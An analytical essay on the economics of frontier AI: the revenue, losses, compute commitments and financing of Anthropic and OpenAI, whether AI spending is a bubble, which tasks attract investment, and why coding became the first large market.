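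Growth had slowed somewhat by the autumn. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. That is growth of 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year, which is about the two companies' combined growth rate in 2025, a rate You and Bye considered a record.

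OpenAI's slowdown looks more serious. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Forlini partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model only came out in mid-November, so it can't explain a flat October. Insiders cited in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, say customers haven't increased their spending. But two months is a short period, and the run rate had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI says its business with companies doubled in the third quarter and its advertising is growing quickly.

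Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable. Anthropic records the full price of a sale through a cloud provider as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays $100 in such a sale and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports $70, although both have $70 left to pay their other costs. Both methods follow accounting rules. In September OpenAI gave investors a figure of $70 billion, calculated roughly in Anthropic's way, when its own method gave $50 billion. The combined run rate of $105 billion therefore adds two different measures of revenue. The growth rates are more reliable than the total, as long as the share of sales that goes through cloud providers doesn't change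 much.

### Losses and commitments

Neither company has yet shown that it can pay for its growth out of revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed compute bought on short contracts, which costs significantly more than compute bought on its multi-year ones. It also took $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it would have earned 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

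Anthropic's much larger headline losses are mostly an accounting effect. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of this to an adjustment related to financing agreements. Investors had bought notes they could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accountants count that increase as a loss.

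OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its entire run rate at the end of the year. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that pace.

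Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It must pay $70 billion of this within twelve months, which is about a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford that because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. The remaining $825 billion equals twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can spread the payments over many years, but it could hardly have signed these contracts without expecting its revenue to multiply.

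### Lead times

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait for construction. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to turn an investment into working compute:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
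| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip plant | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time for a new system. This slows growth because investors who are unsure of the return prefer to spend in steps. They pay for one system, see how much it earns, and then decide on the next. With longer lead times, they wait longer for that evidence. One estimate put OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate somebody would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

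So far the slowdown hasn't come. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would triple its compute spending in 2026. The same mid-2025 analysis projected that Hyperion, a data center Meta is building, would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Investors also didn't wait for each result before paying for the next step, probably because they had already learned much of what they wanted to know from the fast-growing revenue of existing models. Chip plants are a harder constraint, since more money from customers doesn't make them much faster to build, and the industry is only beginning to reach the scale at which it needs many new ones.

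### The share of world compute

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that the total was probably less than half even when xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta are included. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, and older uses such as choosing posts and advertisements to show on Instagram.

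Suppose the two companies start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's supply triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Midway through the sixth year they would need more chips than exist. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

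In practice they would reach a limit sooner, because the owners of the chips have their own uses for them. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. People call them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Some owners will rent to a competitor if the price is high enough. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025.

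Once the two companies can't increase their share, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry does. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, the world's spending on chips and data centers would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in frontier compute would have to slow within a few years, though it wouldn't stop.

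### Capital expenditure, cash and debt

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets, mainly chips and data centers. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected over $1 trillion for 2027. The Next Web cites forecasts that the five hyperscalers will spend $534 billion more in 2027 than in 2025.

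The compute identity also works for the industry as a whole. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has grown about 70% a year, and multiplying that by the yearly improvement in chips (1.7 × 1.49) gives 2.5, which matches the rate at which the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing. If capital expenditure rises from $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027, as analysts forecast, it will grow by only 37%. With the same improvement in chips, newly sold compute would then double that year instead of growing 2.5-fold, which would be a noticeable slowdown unless analysts raise their forecasts again.

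Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for most of this from their other businesses. Epoch AI compared their capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any. Cash flow is growing by only 23% a year, more slowly than capital expenditure, so on current trends capital expenditure overtakes it around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point by the middle of the year, and Amazon was about to. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is projected to follow in early 2027, Meta later that year, and Microsoft in 2028. In the year to March 2026, Amazon had only $1.2 billion left after its investments, down from about $26 billion the year before.

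All five companies are still profitable, and their profits are rising. A company that pays $50 billion for chips and expects them to last five years counts only $10 billion a year as a cost, so its profit can grow while its cash shrinks. To keep increasing their investment, they have to borrow, sell shares or lease. FactSet (2026) found in July that they were doing all three.

Developers without the finances of a hyperscaler can also borrow if another company takes on part of the risk. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's infrastructure. Lenders provided $34.5 billion of it to a company created to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits when developers use more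 TPUs, must take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Google similarly backs the loans for five data centers.

Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. This overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the lenders at 8.5% are also the last to be repaid. Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and the speed of these deals supports him. Anthropic announced the project when its run rate was below $9 billion. But only 13% of the money for the chips came from lenders who relied on Anthropic and the chips alone, so the deal is as much evidence of Broadcom's creditworthiness as of Anthropic's.

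### Power

The availability of electricity limits AI more than its price does. A typical one-gigawatt data center, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Even if electricity made up the whole operating cost, doubling its price would add less than $1 billion a year, which a developer would pay rather than leave $38 billion of equipment idle.

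OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, building the other 10 would cost about $380 billion. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so developers look for sites that already have a grid connection and permits. Anthropic's five data centers at such sites belong to several companies and range from 168 to 430 megawatts. Developers can get more power sooner by spreading their chips over many of these sites, but this makes it harder to use all the chips for a single training run.

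### Forecasts based on what developers can afford

Forecasters have tried since 2018 to estimate how long training budgets could keep growing. *AI and Compute*, published that year by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. They argued that the trend could continue for several more years given enough economic incentive. At the time, the largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

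Ryan Carey replied the same year in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* that the money would run out. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because chips got cheaper much more slowly than experiments grew. Even with government spending on the scale of the Apollo program, the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically.

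The trend in OpenAI's 2018 chart ended almost at once. If it had continued, the largest model of mid-2020 would have used about 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of the chart. GPT-3 used roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Carey's upper limit held, but it doesn't explain why the trend ended, because a training run like GPT-3's cost only a few million dollars and large technology companies could easily have paid for one a hundred times as big. They probably saw no product that would earn the money back.

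In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then asked when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much compute. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this figure would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output.

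Her forecast for 2025 was good. Outside estimates put the cost of training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of that year, at about half a billion dollars. Five years earlier, the largest runs had cost perhaps a hundredth as much. Her growth rate after 2025 looks much too low. She assumed spending would double every two years, or grow 1.4-fold a year, but training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. If they kept rising that fast from Grok 4's level, they passed her forecast during 2026.

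Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated in their own *AI and Compute* (2022) that if the 2018 trend continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by about 2026. They expected growth in compute to slow soon because of the cost, a limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of making so many chips work together. They advised researchers to rely more on better algorithms. They were right that the old trend could not continue, but training compute kept growing 5-fold a year, and OpenAI was training GPT-4 in 2022.

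OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was about $28 million, so Lohn and Musser had no commercial record from which to predict a compute budget of $50 billion four years later. The forecasts all misjudged how much developers would expect to earn from their next model. Actual spending depends on those expectations, while a limit such as 1% of national output only sets a maximum. Expected earnings were too low to sustain the trend in 2018, and after ChatGPT they rose faster than any of these forecasters had allowed for.

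### Whether the spending is a bubble

In a bubble, investors spend so much on assets that revenue growth falls far short of what is needed to recover the cost. To estimate the revenue needed, suppose that companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and that investors want a 10% annual return. The equipment must bring in about $264 billion a year. If the companies spend another $1 trillion every year, the revenue needed reaches $1.3 trillion a year by the fifth year.

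You and Bye cite an estimate that the entire generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If the market tripled every year, it would reach $1.3 trillion in less than two years. At 50% growth a year it would take nearly five years, and at 20% about ten, by which time most of the equipment would be obsolete. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because buildings last longer than chips and many of the chips earn money by improving advertisements and recommendations, but it also leaves out the staff and electricity that revenue has to pay for.

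People who see a bubble can point to OpenAI's flat revenue and to falling prices. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Suppliers' guarantees are another warning sign. In the late 1990s, manufacturers such as Lucent lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment. This made demand look stronger than it was, and the manufacturers lost heavily when those customers failed. On December 4, 2026, after the report about OpenAI, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though investors were also reacting to its chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee. OpenAI was having trouble raising $20 billion even after lowering its valuation.

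The best evidence against a bubble is that customers already use what companies have built. In the spring of 2026 many providers had no chips left to rent out, whereas telephone companies in 2001 had laid far more cable than anyone needed. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated, in figures reported by Epoch AI, that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Much of developers' losses is also a choice, since they could get closer to a profit within months by moving chips from research to paying customers, as long as customers wanted the extra capacity. In early December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

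High demand at today's prices doesn't guarantee a return, because developers sell some of that capacity at a loss. The evidence fits a bubble in particular companies better than one in AI as a whole. OpenAI needs growth to resume soon, while Microsoft could write off its AI investments and remain very profitable. The outcome for the industry depends on whether revenue keeps at least doubling through 2027 and 2028, and two slow months at one company are too little evidence to predict that.

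### What a crash would stop

If share prices fell, the chips in data centers would still be there. After the telephone companies failed, others bought their cables cheaply and used them for decades. AI chips lose their value faster than cables. At the current rate of improvement, a dollar in five years will buy seven times as much compute as it does now, so cheap second-hand chips would help new owners for a few years at most. The trained models would also remain, and running them costs far less than developing their successors.

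Even a severe cut in spending would slow the growth of compute without reversing it. If companies halved their spending on chips for a year, each dollar would still buy about 50% more compute, so they would add about three quarters as much compute as the year before. Growth in training compute would slow more than growth in total compute, because companies short of cash would protect the inference that customers pay for.

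*Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum essay from the spring of 2025, makes the most direct case that a market crash would delay advanced AI. It argues that investors valued OpenAI as a possible successor to Google or Facebook, and would demand profits in the next bear market. Companies would then move money and staff from research to products such as customer service agents, and progress would slow. The essay considered an AI that does AI research unprofitable until the very end. But research and products turned out to overlap more than the essay assumed, since coding tools became the main source of new revenue and also help developers build the next model.

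One reply to the essay makes the stronger objection that if investors stopped funding frontier AI, it could continue inside profitable technology companies or with state support, since Google was already among the leaders and neither the United States nor China would want to lose the race. The hyperscalers' share of the world's chips supports this. In a crash, some developers would probably lose their independence, and their researchers and chips would go to companies with other sources of income. The most lasting damage would be to projects that need investors' confidence for years before they earn anything, especially new chip plants. If manufacturers canceled new plants in 2027, the resulting chip shortage would appear around 2031, perhaps well after investors had regained confidence.

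## Which tasks attract investment

Expected earnings limit a developer's budget and influence which tasks the developer spends it on. The economic theory of directed technical change holds that research moves toward the uses that promise the most profit. If that is right, a forecaster could predict what AI will be good at from what people will pay for.

### How profit directs research

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) analyzes two forces that influence which inventions attract research. The market size effect draws research toward inventions that many people can use, because more buyers then share its cost. The price effect draws research toward inventions whose output sells for a high price. These effects often conflict, since plentiful things tend to be cheap.

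Which effect is stronger depends on how easily buyers can substitute one kind of work for another. Suppose a country has few skilled workers and many unskilled ones. If several unskilled workers can easily do the job of a skilled one, scarcity hardly raises the price of skilled work, and inventors profit more from tools for the large unskilled workforce. If skilled work has no good substitute, scarcity raises its price so much that tools for the few skilled workers are more profitable. Acemoglu uses this framework to ask why the new technologies of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries favored unskilled workers, while those of the later twentieth century favored skilled ones.

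Such inventions make workers more productive. An invention that does the work itself has a different market, namely the wages that employers would save. The size of that market is the number of workers times what each of them costs. In either case, a developer can estimate its expected profit as

chance of success × (revenue − running costs) − cost of research.

Two hypothetical projects would each create $3 billion of value a year. The first would automate half the work of 100,000 insurance claims handlers, who each cost their employers $60,000 a year. The second is an app that would plan meals for 50 million people and give each of them $60 of value a year.

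| Per year | Claims tool | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|
| Value created | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Who pays | Insurers, 30% of the wages saved | 3% of users, $60 each |
| Revenue | $900 million | $90 million |
| Running costs | $100 million | $150 million |
| Left to pay for research | $800 million | None (a $60 million loss) |

Insurers pay because the saving shows up in their accounts. Most people who like the meal planner won't pay, since they are used to free apps, but they still cost money to serve. (Advertisers might make up the difference.)

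The research can still be too expensive or too risky. Suppose the claims tool costs $2 billion to develop, has a one in three chance of working, and would sell for five years before a better product replaced it. Its expected earnings are about $1.3 billion, less than the development cost, so the developer should not build it. A forecaster who looked only at wage bills would wrongly predict that it would be built.

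### The case that profit favors replacing workers

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes the AI companies as believing that you won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much to replace you. Labor costs are a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, so replacing even a fraction of that labor would bring in trillions.

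Actual prices fit this only partly. Companies pay less than $75 a month on average, or under $900 a year, for each non-coding user of Claude Enterprise, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). But OpenAI has charged $2,400 a year for ChatGPT Pro, and banks pay around $30,000 a year for a Bloomberg terminal, which helps traders do their jobs. Employers evidently pay thousands for a tool if the person using it is valuable enough.

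It is clearer that employers pay much more than consumers do. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% would use ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic's revenue is at least comparable to OpenAI's, even allowing for their different accounting. This supports the comparison between the claims tool and the meal planner, but it doesn't show whether employers are buying tools to replace workers or to assist them.

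In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) explains why several groups favor automation (machines that do what people already do) over augmentation (machines that help people do new things). Labor is the biggest expense for almost every company. Managers can also test a machine against a worker on a familiar task, which is hard to do with a new one. Researchers who copy a human ability know from the start that it is possible. US tax law also favors automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees owes no payroll tax.

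Brynjolfsson thinks this leads companies away from larger gains. He imagines that engineers had automated all the work of ancient Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and a lot of free time, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services.

Even if augmentation is worth more than automation, profit doesn't lead companies to it, partly because a company can't keep all of the gain. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that each dollar spent on machine learning may require nine dollars for intangible human capital, such as training. Workers can take that training to a competitor. An employer who automates a known task gets the saving without this risk.

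Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that companies automate too much, even judged only by total output. Suppose a worker costs an employer $20 an hour, including $3 of tax, and could produce $15 an hour in her next-best job. A machine that does the work for $18 an hour saves the employer $2. But society spends $18 on the machine to free labor worth only $15 elsewhere, so it is $3 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo also blamed large technology companies, whose business is built around automation, and thought researchers were neglecting uses of AI that create new tasks for people, for example in teaching and health care.

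I find the logic of this example hard to fault, but it only shows that there is more automation than is ideal. The size of the excess depends on the gap between what workers cost and what they could produce elsewhere, which varies by job and country.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from tasks to decisions. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers, so a company that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the compute and owes no minimum wage or social security contributions for the copy. People who expect a machine to take over a job also stop learning it, and employers stop training them, so human workers can start to become a worse alternative before the machine works.

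That last effect is the most likely to appear early because it requires only an expectation. The pressure to stop requiring human approval depends on how much mistakes cost. A bank that is liable for every bad loan has reason to keep checking an AI system's decisions even if the system is right more often than the bank's staff, at least until the checks cost more than they save.

Companies may feel this pressure even when none of them gains in the end. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates to take customers from its rivals, but because they all do so, their market shares don't change. Laid-off workers also spend less. If ten equal firms share the market and a layoff costs the industry $20,000 in sales, the firm responsible loses only $2,000 and its rivals lose the rest. Better AI makes the problem worse in this model because it increases what each firm hopes to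 gain. The lost sales would be much smaller if laid-off workers quickly found new jobs at similar pay.

### Assistance, replacement and slow adoption

One reply is that software often both replaces workers and assists them. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap* quotes the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb as saying that "one person's substitute is another's complement". Suppose the developer of the claims tool redesigns it so that each handler settles twice as many claims, and sells it as an assistant. If the number of claims stays the same, insurers need half as many handlers, the same reduction as with the original tool.

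The effect on jobs therefore depends on whether people buy more of the product when it gets cheaper. Brynjolfsson gives the example of the jet engine, which allowed each pilot to carry far more passengers per hour. Air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Insurance claims probably wouldn't grow like that, since cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents. So even if profit reliably draws AI toward expensive labor, that alone isn't enough to forecast how many jobs will be lost.

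Another reply is that a tool can be impressive and still not be worth using. Somebody has to instruct it and check its work, and Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, build a model around the time this takes. In simplified form, a worker adopts a tool if

c × m > w,

where c is how much the tool produces per hour of supervision, m is a number between 0 and 1 for how well that output fits what the job most needs, and w is what an hour of the worker's own effort contributes. With w set to 1, a tool with c = 3 is worth adopting in a job where m is 0.5 but not in one where m is 0.3. A program that drafts contracts very quickly is of little use to a lawyer whose clients mainly want her to argue in court.

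In the model, a worker may also settle into using the tool for only two hours a day, because additional output of one kind becomes less valuable as the tool produces more of it. This is somewhat reassuring for people worried about complete delegation, but only until the tool improves enough to pass a second threshold, where using it all the time is worthwhile. Near the first threshold, small improvements can cause a large jump in adoption. Slow adoption to date is therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

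MediaPost reports that more than 60% of American AI users say they use it for their jobs. The share of all workers must be lower, because this figure leaves out people who don't use AI. It also includes people who use AI for work as little as once a month.

Customer support is a good place to look for AI's effects on jobs because the work is text and speech and employers measure it closely. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, with the least experienced gaining 34% and the best gaining little. With that average gain, the company could have handled the same number of issues with about 12% fewer agents.

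Evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to follow workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service and software development. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including customer support, to official records. They found practically no effect on earnings or hours, and users reported saving about 3% of their time.

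The two findings are compatible if employers mostly respond by hiring fewer beginners, which would hardly show up in an average across all workers. Danish employers may also have been slower to respond. Both studies use data from before agents spread through offices in 2026, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the systems companies now sell.

### The closure of Sora

In 2026 OpenAI had to choose between a product that many people enjoyed and products that businesses paid for. It had previewed Sora, a video generator, in February 2024, and released a phone app at the end of September 2025. Users could upload a short video of themselves, describe a scene, and get a clip of themselves in it. The app passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). In December Disney agreed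 to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

On October 30 the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, had already called its economics "completely unsustainable", according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. The article also cites an analyst's estimate that a ten-second clip cost $1.30 and a Forbes estimate that Sora cost $15 million a day. The Wall Street Journal later gave a much lower figure, a loss of about $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

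The Journal's figure of $1 million a day is more plausible than the Forbes figure of $15 million. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million pays for 11.5 million clips a day and $1 million pays for about 770,000. Sora had about a million daily users at its peak, but soon had fewer than half that. With 500,000 users, the Forbes figure would require 23 clips per person per day, when free users could make about five. The Journal's figure implies one or two. Even a loss of $1 million a day works out to about $60 a month per user, three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

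Downloads of the app had also fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* reports that in mid-March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026. It shut the app on April 26 and scheduled the API, which let other companies' software use the model, to close on September 24. The Disney deal ended before any money had changed hands.

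OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the closure would free resources for the company's next models. According to the Journal, OpenAI had already moved Sora's compute to a new model, code-named Spud, that was meant to run its coding and business products. It also turned down the Sora team's proposal to train another video model. The researchers moved to work on simulations of the physical world, which OpenAI hopes to use in robotics.

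The loss alone probably didn't force OpenAI to shut down Sora. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The chips' other uses mattered more. Sources' *Why OpenAI killed Sora* describes how chips used to make videos were unavailable for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while employees were under great pressure to catch up with Anthropic. Without a chip shortage, OpenAI might have kept Sora running for a long time.

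OpenAI had other reasons to close it. Copyright holders and the estates of dead celebrities had complained, and The Decoder reports that people inside the company worried that low-quality videos made for engagement were hurting the brand. OpenAI was also considering going public. Because all of these reasons favored the same decision, we can't tell from this case how much each one counted. Needing the chips for something better is also a more flattering explanation for the company to give than a loss of public interest.

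AI video can be a sensible investment for other companies even if it was a distraction for OpenAI. By the time OpenAI announced Sora's closure, models from Google, ByteDance, xAI and Kling ranked well above Sora's best one. Google owns YouTube and ByteDance developed TikTok, so they can use a video model in ways that OpenAI can't.

Sora's closure was hard to predict from its costs. Simo was praising Sora and hinting at bringing it into ChatGPT seven weeks before the closure, and Disney had been ready to invest $1 billion a few months earlier. Both knew more about those costs than any outside forecaster did.

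### Why coding came first

While Sora was losing users, coding revenue was growing very fast. InterCapital, an investment site, puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Fudan University puts Sora's total revenue at about $2.1 million, less than Claude Code was earning in a day by November. Fudan's figure may be unreliable, because the same page seems to misread Forbes' yearly cost estimate as money already spent. The Claude Code figures leave out programmers who pay for Claude through other companies' tools.

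OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic gained customers among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel called Anthropic the clear winner in making money from AI models and gave Claude Code much of the credit (*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, 2026).

Total wages alone would not have been enough to predict that coding would come first. Software developers in the US earned about $230 billion, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2023. That is a very attractive market, but registered nurses earned about $300 billion, and general and operations managers about $450 billion.

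Earlier forecasters mostly focused on jobs other than programming. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), a well-known study of which jobs computers could take over, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation and application software developers about 4%. They were judging technical feasibility, and they assumed that creative work would be hard for machines. Events at OpenAI also suggest that the ability to write code came before the plan to sell it. Its researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs, though they hadn't trained it specifically for programming. They then trained a version on code, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub turned it into a product in 2021.

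The best prediction I know of is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It predicted that coding automation would arrive in early 2026, which was about right. But the company in the scenario focuses on coding mainly because it wants AI to speed up its own research, and customers' wage bills play a smaller part. Programmers were also already paying for AI tools by April 2025, so this was a forecast of how fast a known market would grow.

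Coding had a big technical advantage. A developer can give a model a programming problem and tests that a correct program must pass. The model writes many attempts, a computer runs the tests, and training adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. No human has to grade the attempts, so the developer can repeat this millions of times and pay only for the compute. Programmers had also put enormous amounts of code online for free, often with a record of each mistake and its fix. Nothing comparable exists for management, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right, and nobody can rerun the company with a different one.

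Comparing tasks that are either easy to check or in demand, but not both, helps separate the two effects. Competition mathematics is easy to check, but hardly anyone pays for it. Progress was still rapid, and in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ease of checking therefore seems to be enough to produce ability, but it wasn't enough to produce revenue. Management has a huge wage bill, but its results are slow and hard to check, and it didn't become the first big market.

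This comparison is imperfect because expected profit may have played some part in mathematics too. Developers worked on it partly because they hoped the skill would carry over to coding and science. I still think the most likely explanation is that coding got ahead of other expensive work because it was technically easier, and that demand then determined how much compute developers moved to it.

Better models also increase demand for AI coding tools, but they may not do the same for chat. Several OpenAI employees told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati that improvements in the model's intelligence had stopped mattering to most ChatGPT users. Someone who wants a recipe is already satisfied, but a programmer whose agent fails on a third of her tasks will notice one that fails on a tenth, and will probably pay for it. A developer that expects its next model to be smarter therefore has reason to look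 for customers who can use the added intelligence.

Developers also use their own coding models. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Claude now writes 90% of its own code. A better coding model therefore lowers the cost of developing the next one, even before anyone outside the company buys it. This benefit, which the formula for expected profit leaves out, may be the main reason developers would have invested heavily in coding even if the market had been half the size.

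The next large market after coding should help show how much each cause matters. If ease of checking matters more, investment should go next to work such as chip design and finding security flaws, where a computer can test the result. If the size of wage bills matters more, developers should spend heavily on AI for management and health care paperwork, even though they would need expensive human experts to grade the training examples.

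## General agents or specialised services

A developer that has chosen its markets must still decide whether to serve them with one system or many. Forecasters argued about this years before anyone sold a general AI agent. They argued mostly from incentives and still disagreed, so the dispute is a good test of whether economics can give a definite answer about the kind of AI companies build.

### Agents and services

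An AI service does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time, according to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*. A translation program, for example, takes a document, returns it in another language and stops. A general agent can do many kinds of work. OpenAI launched one, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 with the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

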